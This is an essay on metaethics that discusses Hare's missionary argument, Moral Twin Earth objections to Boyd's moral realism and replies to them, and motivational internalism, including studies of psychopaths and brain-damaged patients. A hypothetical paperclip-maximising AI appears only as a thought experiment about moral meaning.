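R. M. Hare, whom Mackie was arguing against, made an argument about meaning that still helps expressivists. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagined a missionary who arrives on an island of cannibals with a grammar book, which says that the islanders' most general word of praise happens to be "good". The missionary applies the word to meek and gentle people, while the islanders apply it to bold, burly people who collect more scalps than average. His choices astonish them, but they understand that he is praising the meek.

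Hare then supposed that "good" was a descriptive word, like "red". The missionary's word would mean, among other things, that a person commits no murders, and the islanders' word would mean that he collects many scalps. If the missionary called a man with no scalps good and the islanders said that he wasn't, both statements could be true, and they would not be disagreeing. But the missionary has come to change the islanders' morals, and Hare thought he could use their word to do it. As Merli explains in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Hare concluded that the evaluative meaning of "good" is primary, and that a purely descriptive account leaves out the endorsement.

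Hare assumed that a descriptive word gets its meaning from the standards people use to apply it. Later work on reference gave realists a reason to doubt this assumption.

### Water on another planet

In the 1970s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long, complicated chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst. Putnam set the story in 1750, before modern chemistry, so that people on both planets would describe what they called "water" in the same way. He thought "water" still referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If a traveller from Earth says her glass is full of water and her Twin says it isn't, they are probably not contradicting each other.

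This helped realists such as Boyd, who holds that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use. The missionary and the cannibals could have very different standards and still be talking about the same thing, provided the same property regulated both uses of "good". But the theory also implies that people who use a word in much the same way can refer to different things, if different properties regulate their uses of it.

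Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used this implication against Boyd in 1991. They imagined a Moral Twin Earth where people use "good" and "right" to judge actions, characters and institutions, and to reason about well-being. These people usually do what they call right, and normally treat it as more important than other considerations. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that a consequentialist property, such as producing the most happiness, regulates the use of these words on Earth, while a deontological property, such as obeying certain rules even when breaking them would do more good, regulates it on Moral Twin Earth. The difference comes from temperament, as the Twins feel guilt more intensely than we do and sympathy less intensely.

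Suppose Ana has promised her boat to a fisherman for Saturday, and a family then asks to borrow it for a birthday trip. Lending it to the family would produce more happiness overall, even allowing for the fisherman's disappointment and the damage to trust. A visitor from Earth says it would be right to break the promise and a Twin says it would not, so they seem to disagree.

They would also go on arguing after learning the semantics. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, contrasts this with Putnam's case, where the traveller withdraws her objection once she learns that the Twins use "water" for XYZ, but the visitor who learns that a different property regulates the Twins' "right" will still insist that the family should have the boat.

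### From "they disagree" to "Boyd is wrong"

With the assumptions that McPherson identifies written out, the argument is as follows:

1. Suppose that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use.
2. Different properties regulate "right" on Earth and on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So "right" refers to different properties on the two planets.
4. Moral concepts are not relative, so people who share a moral concept always refer to the same property with it.
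5. So Earthlings and Twins have different concepts of right.
6. If one person says "right" and another says "not right", they genuinely disagree only if they have the same concept of right.
7. So the visitor and the Twin do not genuinely disagree about the boat.
8. But they do genuinely disagree.
9. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 4 rules out the relativist response that the two planets share a concept that refers to a different property on each. Most replies concern steps 6 and 8. Some philosophers, including Elliott and Isserow in *Moral Kombat* (2024), reject step 6 because they think people can disagree in their beliefs even when they mean different things by their words.

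The same method works against many other theories. If a realist says certain facts determine what "right" refers to, the critic imagines people who use the word for the same purposes but for whom those facts are slightly different. Horgan and Timmons have used it against Jackson's moral functionalism. It also threatens the fixed-subject view, because the Twins' stronger guilt and weaker sympathy might leave them, like Victor, with different values from ours even after ideal reflection.

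A realist could avoid this by leaving open which property moral words refer to, but then she could not say that either planet was mistaken. Freiman describes this as a choice between relativism and indeterminacy. Copp and Brink have looked for a middle way by giving moral words some descriptive meaning and letting causes settle the rest of what they refer to. McPherson points out that with too much description, we can sensibly ask, as Moore did, whether things that fit the description are really good, and with too little, the Moral Twin Earth problem returns. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, replied that Copp's attempt only makes the difficulties plainer.

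In *Troubles on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (1992) also used the example to revive Mackie's complaint that moral facts would be very strange. Nearly everyone accepts that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, for example in who gets hurt. Realists say this dependence is no more mysterious than the way mental facts depend on physical ones. Horgan and Timmons agree that such dependence can be harmless, but only if someone explains it. Boyd's semantics seemed to explain it, because if "good" refers to a cluster of natural properties, goodness could hardly vary while those properties stayed the same. If his semantics is false, realists need another explanation.

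Error theorists face this problem too, as McPherson notes, because they also think that moral words are meant to describe something. They have to say what property the visitor and the Twin are both talking about, even if nothing has it. Hare's explanation is simpler, since he can say that one of them is recommending that Ana break her promise and the other that she keep it.

### Filling in the story

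Merli offers realists three arguments, and the first is that the Moral Twin Earth story leaves out too much. Boyd can allow for a great deal of moral disagreement on Earth without concluding that we mean different things. For the Twins to mean something different from us, their practice would have to lead to different conclusions even after as much inquiry as possible, so somewhat different opinions aren't enough.

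Suppose both planets have completed their inquiries. Everyone on Earth has considered every argument for keeping promises at the cost of happiness and has a seemingly decisive objection to each, and everyone on Moral Twin Earth has an answer to each objection. The visitor explains how much the birthday trip would mean to the family, but the Twins have already heard that argument and have a reply that satisfies them all. Neither side can offer anything the other would count as a reason to reconsider. Merli suggests that we might now doubt whether they are talking about the same thing.

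He also has an explanation for why we saw a disagreement at first. Our own moral thinking is unfinished and includes both a concern for happiness and respect for promises, so the two planets' views sound like two sides of an argument we are still having.

The drawback of Merli's reply is that it relies on the idea of an end of inquiry. McPherson points out that if this only means the point at which people stop inquiring, they might have stopped because of effective propaganda, which would not show that they had changed the subject. Followers of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko were badly mistaken about heredity, but they were still talking about heredity. If the end of inquiry means the point at which people have inquired as they *should*, the two planets may also disagree about how people should inquire, and a critic can construct a new Twin Earth case for "ideal inquiry".

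In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen defends Boyd by appealing to a condition in Boyd's theory that critics often overlook. On that theory, people refer to goodness only if their use of "good" lets them find out more about it. So if the two planets' uses of "good" would converge as people kept reasoning, leaving aside flukes and bias, the same property was probably regulating both all along, and Boyd can accept that the planets disagree.

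If they would not converge, a realist will say that at most one planet is getting closer to the truth about goodness. So something must have gone wrong on the other, and Väyrynen considers three possibilities:

- Its people don't use "good" for the same purposes.
- They started with too many false beliefs to be able to correct them.
- Their methods of reasoning are unreliable about goodness.

Each possibility conflicts with a similarity that made the original story convincing. Väyrynen concludes that it is no longer clear that speakers on the two planets are talking about the same thing, but Horgan and Timmons's argument depends on this being clear.

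This improves Boyd's position, because it shows that nobody can simply stipulate that both planets reason equally well and still fail to converge. But the defence depends on the condition, which Väyrynen says he cannot settle. Boyd must also rely on convergence to say that we disagree with people whose morality differs greatly from ours. He has suggested that if two communities developed incommensurable ways of achieving human flourishing, "good" might partly refer to both.

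Neither reply gives us a reason to say that Clippy disagrees with us. Suppose that Clippy has its own word, "clipright", for whichever act produces the most paperclips. We don't need to imagine centuries of further inquiry to see that it would be pointless for Clippy and Maria to argue over whether mending the flood barrier is "clipright", because she can accept Clippy's answer and go on mending it. Clippy learns more about paperclip production by investigating, but this knowledge has no tendency to become knowledge of what people need.

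### Accepting that they don't disagree

A realist can also accept step 7 and reject step 8. The visitor and the Twin would then both speak truly, but about different properties. In *Good as Usual* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson questions the common view that this would end realism. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees. Neither planet makes its claims true just by believing them. Which property a word picks out does depend on its speakers, but that is true of every word. Clarke-Doane adds that Boyd made much the same point in 1988.

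This changes the balance considerably. Even if Moral Twin Earth shows that our moral words don't reach as far as we assumed, it doesn't show that there are no objective truths for us to state with them. (Clarke-Doane's own worry is that knowing such truths about both properties would not settle what to do.)

A serious problem remains. The visitor can truly say that the Twins are acting wrongly when they insist that Ana keep her promise, but she can't say that they are mistaken when they call their conduct right. Critics of realism will find this position hard to distinguish from the relativism of Maria and Victor.

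The realist also has to explain why the two seem to disagree. Philosophers who take this line say that readers have missed hidden details of the case, or that the impression comes from readers' limited knowledge. Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, argues that neither explanation saves their view. Horgan and Timmons (2015), in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the same intuitions against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to explain them away. They argue that the best explanation of why we have these intuitions gives us reason to trust them.

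Freiman's comparison with water makes it especially hard to attribute the argument between the visitor and the Twin to ignorance. They could know everything about each other's vocabulary and still go on arguing. A realist can answer that they are arguing about whether Ana should break her promise, in whatever sense of "should" would decide what she does. That answer is plausible, but it means the visitor was wrong to think the Twins had false beliefs about right and wrong.

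It is much easier to accept that we don't disagree with Clippy. Yudkowsky already says this about the Babyeaters and the pebble-sorters. But our willingness to say it about pebble-sorters doesn't show that we should say it about people who resent liars and feel ashamed of breaking promises.

### Do we understand the Twins' language?

Janice Dowell, in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2016), doubts that our intuitions about the Twins are evidence of anything. A competent speaker's intuitions about her own language are evidence because she has learned how people use its words. An English speaker can tell that "bachelor" doesn't apply to a married man, even if she has never thought about why. But the Twins speak an imaginary language that only looks like English. No reader has learned it, so readers' opinions about what its word "right" means have no special authority.

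Putnam's example is less exposed to this objection because its main question is whether the liquid on Twin Earth is water. That is a question in English, which English speakers are competent to answer. Horgan and Timmons need us to judge whether somebody else's word means the same as ours.

Dowell's reply has the advantage of applying to every version of the argument that relies on a foreign language. But it may also count against ordinary translation. Translators routinely decide that a foreign word means "wrong" by watching how people use it to criticise, excuse and forbid. Horgan and Timmons describe the Twins' use of "right" in similar terms. Also, "disagree" is an English word, so English speakers might seem qualified to say whether the visitor and the Twin disagree. Dowell could answer that we can't apply "disagree" correctly until we know what the two people mean.

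Critics of Boyd can also look for examples within a single language. Suppose the people in Maria's village come to see that equality is good in itself, not just a means to peace. From then on, equality helps regulate their use of "good". We would normally say that they had learned something about goodness, not that they had changed the meaning of the word. Boyd may be able to say this too, if equality belonged to the cluster all along, but he can't dismiss the case by saying that it involves speakers of a different language.

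Dowell's doubt also counts against some claims about Clippy. If intuitions about an unfamiliar language are worthless, we can't rely on a feeling that "clipright" doesn't mean "right". We need an argument from how Clippy uses the word. The doubt doesn't apply to the Clippy who learned English at the village council, because in that case we are judging how someone uses our own language.

### What could keep the reference the same?

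In the remaining replies, philosophers accept that the Twins disagree with us and look for something that could make the Twins' word refer to the same thing as ours. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and McPherson, proposed that some properties are *reference magnets*. According to this idea, which comes from David Lewis, some ways of grouping things follow the structure of the world better than others. When people's use of a word fits several properties about equally well, the word refers to the one that marks a real division in nature.

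Suppose, for example, that one tribe sometimes calls pyrite gold, while another refuses to call gold dust gold. The tribes apply the word to slightly different groups of objects. But only one chemical element comes close to matching either tribe's usage, so it is natural to say that both have a word for that element and sometimes make mistakes in using it.

Now suppose there is only one such division near right and wrong. The acts that produce the most happiness are usually also the ones that obey certain rules, since keeping a promise normally makes people better off. Both planets' words would be close enough to refer to the one genuinely moral property, and at least one planet would be wrong about Ana's boat. Mokriski (2020), in *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth*, calls this property a moral "joint in nature".

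The obvious drawback of this view is that we have to believe morality has a natural boundary, and no discovery comparable to that of gold's atomic structure shows that it does. If there is such a boundary, it might also conflict with our considered moral judgments. Simple properties seem the best candidates for reference magnets, so "right" might turn out to refer to maximising happiness even if nearly everybody, on reflection, thought that some promises mattered more.

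McPherson discusses another problem, which he traces to Dreier. Suppose the Twins have two words. They use one to decide, criticise and argue just as we use "right", but a different property regulates it. The other applies to exactly the acts we call right, but they never use it to guide or criticise anybody. The first seems the better translation of "right". If so, being connected to the same property as our word isn't enough to give a word the same meaning.

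Matti Eklund, a philosopher who has written about rival normative concepts, gives a related example, which Clarke-Doane quotes. In it, two communities apply "tasty" to different foods, and one community's word happens to pick out a more natural property, perhaps because all the foods its members like contain a certain chemical element. Nobody would infer that this community has better taste.

The magnet doesn't seem to affect what Clippy's word "clipright" refers to. The act that yields the most paperclips is the right act only by accident, so Clippy's use of the word gives us no reason to think it is a poor attempt to refer to something else. It refers to paperclip production, which is a clear enough thing to talk about. Here the theory fits the common opinion that the Twins disagree with us and Clippy doesn't, but it gets that result from which acts the words apply to, not from what speakers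 do with them.

Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the stability of moral reference without appealing to natural joints. He starts from radical interpretation, the idea that the best overall interpretation of people fixes what they are thinking about. The best interpretation is the one that makes their thoughts and acts as reasonable as possible given their evidence. Suppose people blame whoever does what they call "wrong". If it is reasonable to blame people for acting wrongly, interpreting their word as referring to wrongness makes the best sense of their blaming. This would hold on both planets, even though the Twins hold some different opinions about which acts are wrong. The drawback is that the theory has to assume some moral truths, including truths about when blame is reasonable, to explain how we can think about morality. Clippy blames nobody, so this argument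 does not apply to it.

Freiman's solution draws on an older idea from Geach, who argued that "good", like "big", depends on the kind of thing in question, so that a good lens is good by the standards for lenses. Freiman thinks that a morally good person is likewise good as a human being, so facts about human beings fix the standard. Earthlings and Twins would share that standard if they are the same kind of being. This condition may be a weak point, since Horgan and Timmons stipulate that guilt and sympathy differ throughout the Twins' species. Clippy is not a human being, so neither this standard nor Foot's later theory applies to it.

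### Wedgwood and the role of "ought"

On Ralph Wedgwood's account in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007), a word's role in deciding what to do directly fixes its reference. Philosophers call this approach *conceptual-role semantics*. McPherson introduces the idea with the word "and". Someone who accepts "A and B" exactly when she accepts both parts, and infers each part from the whole, thereby means *and*. The rules she follows determine when her sentences are true, and no natural property has to regulate her use of the word.

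Wedgwood proposes a similar rule for "ought". Someone who judges that she ought to do something commits herself to intending to do it. She may fail to form the intention, just as someone may fail to draw an obvious inference, but then she is inconsistent. He also holds that intention has a built-in aim of doing what is worth choosing. He intends these claims together to fix what "ought" refers to, since a judgement that commits us to an intention is correct only if the intention is correct.

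Wedgwood's theory gives a neat answer to Horgan and Timmons. If the Twins' "ought" commits them to intentions as ours does, it has the same reference as ours, whatever their temperament, and one planet is wrong about what Ana ought to do. If their "ought" doesn't commit them in this way, they have a very different concept, and we can accept that they are talking about something else. Wedgwood also agrees with Hare that the missionary and the cannibals understand each other because their words do the same job, but unlike Hare, he thinks that this job makes the words refer to something.

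Wedgwood's argument depends on the claim that intention aims at what is worth choosing. We can doubt that intending has any aim beyond getting the intended thing done, or that "worth choosing" has the same meaning for every agent. Enoch's shmagent could similarly object that she can settle on plans and carry them out without aiming at what is worth choosing. Wedgwood would have to show that this is impossible or that she wouldn't be intending anything.

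On Wedgwood's theory, it matters which of Yudkowsky's two pictures of Clippy is correct. On the rival-ranking picture, Clippy thinks something like "this is the act to do" and forms an intention because of that thought. The theory then implies that Clippy's thought has the same reference as Maria's "ought", and that Clippy is badly mistaken about what it ought to do. On the purely factual picture, Clippy works out which act produces the most paperclips and then performs it. That thought does not commit a thinker to an intention, since Maria can have it and ignore it. Clippy moves from the calculation to the act because of its wiring, so "clipright" does not mean "ought".

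### Twins who blame and a machine that doesn't

Many readers think that we disagree with the Twins but not with Clippy. One explanation is that the Twins feel guilty, blame each other and argue about what to do, while Clippy only calculates and acts. Another is that the Twins approve of most of the acts we approve of, while Clippy favours quite different ones. We need to separate these two explanations.

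Elliott and Isserow describe people who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and who say that doing what is "obligatory" helps you lose fat and live longer. We would be tempted to say that these people are just talking about exercise. Their case looks much like Clippy's. But they differ from us in two ways at once, since their words apply to different acts and also seem to play a different part in their lives.

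It is more useful to change one thing at a time:

| Speakers | Acts they approve of | Use of the word | Natural verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Twin Earthers | Mostly the same as ours | Deciding, blaming, arguing | Disagreement |
| Guilt-ridden clipmakers | Very different | Deciding, blaming, arguing | Disagreement |
| Clippy with "clipright" | Very different | Labelling the result of a calculation | Different subject |
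| Clippy with a label for whatever Maria calls right | The label matches ours exactly | Predicting what Maria will do | A label for Maria's opinions |

The clipmakers in the second row are an imaginary people who think that everyone should make paperclips. They lie awake after an idle day, scold their children for wasting wire, and argue about whether a bent clip counts. When Maria uses the last tonne of wire to mend the flood barrier, an elder tells her that she should be ashamed. Maria would naturally reply that she has done nothing wrong. We would translate his word for what she did as "wrong" and say that his people had a terrible morality, although their aims are no closer to ours than Clippy's are.

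The clipmaker example suggests that the practical role of the words explains much of the difference. Väyrynen similarly says that the intuition in Moral Twin Earth that "good" refers to the same thing on both planets rests heavily on the stipulation that the word has the same role on both.

The pebble-sorters are a harder case. They argue and even fight wars over which heaps are correct, but many readers readily say that they are only talking about prime numbers. This may be because "correct" describes heaps, so we can accept everything they say about heaps without changing what we do. If a pebble-sorter told Maria that she *ought* to leave the barrier and stack pebbles, she could reject that claim. But our intuitions probably also depend on whether we can recognise anything in the other party's concerns, and perhaps no single feature explains them all.

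Externalists may worry that this makes motivation part of the meaning of moral words. They want to say that Knave and the Clippy at the village council can both talk about what is right, though neither decides or blames by asking what is right. They can answer that a word needs the practical role in a community, not in each speaker. Clippy can borrow "right" from Maria and her neighbours, who use it to criticise and decide, but no community uses Clippy's word "clipright" in that way.

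None of this settles whether the intuition about the Twins is correct. Hare and Wedgwood would say that we see disagreement with people who blame and decide as we do because those people mean the same thing by "right". A realist who accepts step 7 would say that blame and argument only lead us to expect a shared subject, as they usually do among human beings, and that this expectation is wrong in the case of the Twins.

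That choice matters for the fixed-subject view. Readers who agree with Yudkowsky that Clippy isn't mistaken about morality may be responding to Clippy's lack of guilt and blame rather than to its different values. But in his theory, the difference in values is what matters. If the Twins would still hold their values after ideal reflection, he has to treat them as he treats Clippy, however sincerely they reproach us for breaking our promises.

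## Can someone judge an act wrong and not care?

If a moral word needs to play its practical role only in a community as a whole, one member could use the word correctly and be wholly unmoved. Brink called such a person an *amoralist*, someone who accepts that an act is wrong but has no inclination to avoid it.

Suppose Otto, a landlord in Maria's village, has to ask one of two tenants to leave. One is dying, and the other was planning to move anyway. Otto says it would be wrong to evict the dying man and gives excellent reasons. Then he tosses a coin to decide, and evicts the dying man. Otto gains nothing by it, isn't depressed, and feels no guilt afterwards.

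An externalist can take Otto at his word, but many people would not. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues note in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* that we tend to doubt the sincerity of someone who says that eating meat is wrong but shows no sign of wanting to avoid it. This doubt is sensible, since most people who talk like Otto are probably lying or showing off. But judgement internalists need the stronger claim that no clear-headed person could be what Otto appears to be.

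### "Wrong" in inverted commas

Hare gave internalists a way to explain Otto's fluency. He thought people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas, to report what others would call wrong without condemning it themselves. Similarly, an atheist can correctly identify every food a religion counts as unclean without thinking there is anything wrong with eating it.

Brink replied that we can imagine someone who regards a demand as a real moral demand, not just a local convention, and still doesn't care. Suppose Otto is such a person. Everybody else in his village thinks landlords may evict whomever they like, and he works out that they are all mistaken, so he can't be reporting their opinion. The internalist might say that Otto is reporting what the villagers would think if they reasoned better. But then he is tracking something the villagers can get wrong, and a realist will say that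 this is what "wrong" refers to. The two sides now agree about everything Otto can do, but differ over whether his conclusion counts as a moral judgement.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, another externalist, used a more ordinary example in 1999. Virginia has taken risks to help a victim of political persecution. She meets Patrick, who could help another victim while giving up almost nothing, and tells him that he is morally obliged to. Patrick agrees but can't be bothered to help, and he never shows any regret.

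Patrick may be lying to end the conversation, he may be depressed, or he may mean what he says and not care. Svavarsdóttir thinks that evidence about Patrick should decide between these explanations, and that anyone who wants to exclude the last one in advance should give a reason. In a discussion published by the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, she stressed that she had described Patrick's behaviour in terms both sides could accept.

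Internalists could reasonably reinterpret Patrick if, for example, expressivism explained moral thought better than its rivals. Their reason would then come from the theory as a whole. The oddness of amoralists is not enough by itself to justify the reinterpretation, because externalists can explain that oddness by pointing out that such people are rare.

### Is it a fetish to want to do what is right?

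Smith tried to break this deadlock by looking at good people instead of amoralists. His argument in *The Moral Problem* uses an election. Suppose Lena thinks she ought to vote for the libertarians and is keen to do so. The night before, a friend convinces her that she ought to vote for the social democrats. If Lena is good and strong-willed, she will now want to vote for them. The argument then goes roughly like this:

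1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her moral view, her motivation reliably changes too.
2. Internalists can explain this by saying that a moral judgement itself motivates anyone who is rational.
3. Externalists have to find the explanation in some further desire. Lena's old desires favoured the libertarians, so it must be a general desire to do whatever is right.
4. She therefore wants the social democrats to win only because voting for them is right.
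5. But good people care directly about fairness, their friends and other people's welfare. Someone who cares about these things only because it is right to do so has made a fetish of morality.
6. So externalists give a false account of what good people are like.

Philosophers call the two kinds of concern in step 5 *de dicto* and *de re*. Someone who cares *de dicto* about what is right wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, while someone who cares *de re* cares about the things that are in fact right, such as keeping a particular promise.

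Externalists have attacked several of these steps. In *Smith on moral fetishism* (1997), Lillehammer denies that a concern to do what is right as such is a fetish, and adds that direct concern isn't always morally better. A woman who has nursed her difficult father for years may lose her affection for him. If she keeps visiting because she thinks it would be wrong to stop, few of us would call that a fetish. It also doesn't seem strange to want to do whatever is good for one's health before a doctor has explained what that is.

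Svavarsdóttir and others reject step 4, because a good person can have both kinds of concern. Lena's wish to do right may make her listen to her friend. After hearing about families who can't afford a doctor, she may come to care about them for their own sake.

Step 3 is doubtful too. Whatever changed Lena's mind may also have changed her desires. If her friend persuaded her by describing a sick child, sympathy for the child could explain both her new opinion and her new wish, without any general desire to do right. This explanation works less well for dry arguments, but those often fail to motivate people anyway. Plenty of decent people have been convinced by an argument against eating meat and kept eating it. Smith can call them weak-willed, but then he has to define strength of will without assuming the reliable connection between moral judgment and motivation.

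These replies seem enough to defend externalism. Even a successful fetishism argument would not by itself rule out Otto, who is neither good nor irrational in any obvious way. It would give us a reason to prefer the internalist's explanation of Lena, and Smith could then use that explanation to argue that Otto must be either irrational or insincere.

### Patients with frontal brain damage

Adina Roskies looked for real amoralists in hospital records. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she argued that internalists must either make a substantial claim, which she thought the evidence refuted, or weaken their view until it is no longer interesting, for instance by saying that moral judgements motivate everyone unless something interferes.

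Roskies's evidence came from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived an iron rod through his skull, and patients studied by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators. After the injury, such patients may keep their intelligence and their ability to reason about moral problems, yet behave so badly that doctors speak of "acquired sociopathy". Roskies argued that they have normal moral beliefs but no inclination to act on them. She ran no new experiment, and relied partly on the finding that these patients lack the usual small changes in skin conductance when they see something disturbing.

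Skin conductance measures emotional arousal, and someone could have a weak motive without measurable arousal. The patients also make poor decisions about money, work and much else, so they may not be counterexamples to Smith, who says only that moral judgements motivate people who are practically rational.

Michael Cholbi made the opposite objection, that the patients have no moral beliefs. Roskies (2006) replied in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that Cholbi's own commitments required him to attribute such beliefs to the patients to explain their behaviour. But their moral judgements may not be quite normal. In later experiments, patients with this kind of brain damage were more willing than other people to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five.

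Most of the patients also learned to make moral judgements before their injury, when they presumably cared. An internalist could say that their present judgements are moral because they developed from judgements that once moved them. People who suffer similar damage in childhood may never develop normal moral knowledge. That fits Boyd's suggestion that people learn much of what they know about morality through sympathy.

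### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths seem to be better candidates, since many of them plan well and show little guilt. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, a 2010 study by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, tested this idea in the Netherlands by comparing 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 men from the general population. Each man read 21 dilemmas in which harming someone would serve a greater good. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch, and 14 involved harm at close quarters.

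All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The psychopaths also gave similar answers to the other men when asked about the importance of rules such as keeping promises and not stealing. In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care.

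That conclusion goes further than the results. Fourteen people are too few to exclude a moderate difference, and on four of the dilemmas that benefited others, the psychopaths approved of the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often. More importantly, the question after each dilemma was whether the men would do the act, not whether it was wrong. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that people's choices can differ from their judgements. The experiment also did not test whether any particular judgement motivated the man who made it.

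We can be more confident that psychopaths' answers are not wildly different from other people's. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas, which accounts for less than three per cent of the variation in people's answers, and a correlation of 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning. Some of the "unusual" answers were choices to sacrifice one person to save more, as a utilitarian would recommend.

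Another line of research uses the difference between moral and conventional rules. Children as young as three will say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it. *Psychopaths and blame* describes a small study by James Blair in which imprisoned psychopaths tended to treat every kind of transgression as wrong, whatever the authorities said. Some philosophers inferred that psychopaths don't grasp what makes moral rules special. But the prisoners may have condemned everything because they wanted to look good and thought this was the safest answer.

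Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove that incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 prisoners a version of the task that forced them to sort transgressions into moral and conventional ones, so they could not condemn everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but intelligence and some components of the score did.

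This weakens the case for saying that psychopaths can't recognise moral wrongs. But an internalist can say that the prisoners were using "morally wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what society treats as morally wrong. Someone can know which acts those are without having any view of his own. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the 2012 study, now calls psychopathy a disorder of moral appreciation in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, which suggests he doesn't think sorting the acts correctly settles the matter.

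Researchers have tried to separate people's own moral judgments from their knowledge of what society accepts. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which some American participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others on both questions. The choice of example also matters. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathy made more difference to people's judgments about frightening someone than about physically hurting them, which a trolley dilemma would not reveal.

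In *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar treats moral judgement as a natural kind, something whose nature we discover by studying it, so neither side can settle the question by definition. By that standard, he argues, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent. He concludes that they are not clear counterexamples to internalism, though he thinks internalists can't explain their impairment. Given the mixed findings, this is the most plausible reading.

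### What ordinary speakers say

Philosophers who defend a theory of moral judgement may interpret amoralists to fit that theory. In 2002 Shaun Nichols asked students instead. He described John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has killed people for money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Of 26 students, 85% said that John really understood that hurting others is wrong.

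Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated Nichols's study word for word with 93 people recruited online, and only 48% said so. They also thought the story had flaws. John might have been slightly reluctant to kill, and readers might have credited him with understanding because they wanted to blame him. And internalism is a claim about moral belief, whereas Nichols had asked about understanding.

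So the researchers wrote a milder story. Anna is buying a phone, and the shop has two identical ones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She classifies not taking it as "morally wrong", but has no impulse at all to take it. The researchers varied the explanation for her indifference, and in one version they gave her a conflicting motive instead. They asked different groups whether Anna understood, or believed, that not choosing the charitable phone was wrong.

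| Anna's state of mind | Said she understands | Said she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Torn, because she prefers the other phone's colour | 85% | 80% |
| Listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% |
| Lacks empathy | 76% | 46% |
| No explanation given | 55% | 36% |
| Calls acts "wrong" only because others do | 51% | 45% |

Each percentage is based on 33 to 88 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The pattern suggests people expect moral belief to motivate, and make exceptions when they can see what prevented it. Björnsson and colleagues think a majority have some kind of internalist conception of moral belief. They discount much of the apparent support for externalism because people credited Anna with belief about as often when she was only copying others' usage as when she lacked empathy.

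Another of the researchers' results counts against the inverted-commas reply. When they asked whether Anna *herself thinks* it is wrong, 49% said yes in the version where she lacks empathy, but only 20% in the version where she follows others' usage. So nearly half seem to have thought that an Anna with no empathy had a moral opinion of her own and didn't care about it.

An earlier survey by Strandberg and Björklund, *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, favoured the externalists, finding surprisingly little support for the best-known versions of internalism. Both also worked on the later paper, which points out that the stories in the earlier survey did not rule out a little motivation.

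In *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation* (2013), Antti Kauppinen offers a reason why the answers vary so much. He notes that both sides can tell persuasive stories, and he suspects that internalists are often thinking of emotional reactions. If we see a man kicking a dog and it strikes us as wrong, we already want him to stop. But we may work out on paper that we ought to give more to charity without wanting anything new. On his account, a person could hold that belief about charity without any emotional reaction.

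### From human beings to every possible mind

Internalism is usually a claim about what *must* be true of anyone who makes a moral judgement, so no survey or scan of humans could establish it. Everyone who has learned to talk has had a heart, but it doesn't follow that a talking machine would need one. Likewise, even if every human who judged an act wrong were at least slightly motivated to avoid it, this might only reflect how human brains develop.

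In *Motivational Internalism*, a 2015 book review, Nathaniel Sharadin reports that Jesse Prinz wants to treat internalism as a psychological thesis instead of a conceptual one. Evidence about humans could support the psychological thesis, but we couldn't infer anything about Clippy from it.

The evidence could more easily refute internalism. One clear case of a person who judged an act wrong and had no motivation to avoid it would show that moral judgement doesn't necessarily motivate. To refute Smith's version, that person would also have to be rational. The patients and psychopaths don't provide a clear case, because it is uncertain whether their judgements are fully moral, whether their motivation is completely absent, or whether they are rational in the relevant sense. Better experiments could reduce the last two doubts, but the first depends partly on what counts as a moral judgement.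 If an internalist makes motivation part of the definition, no counterexample is possible.

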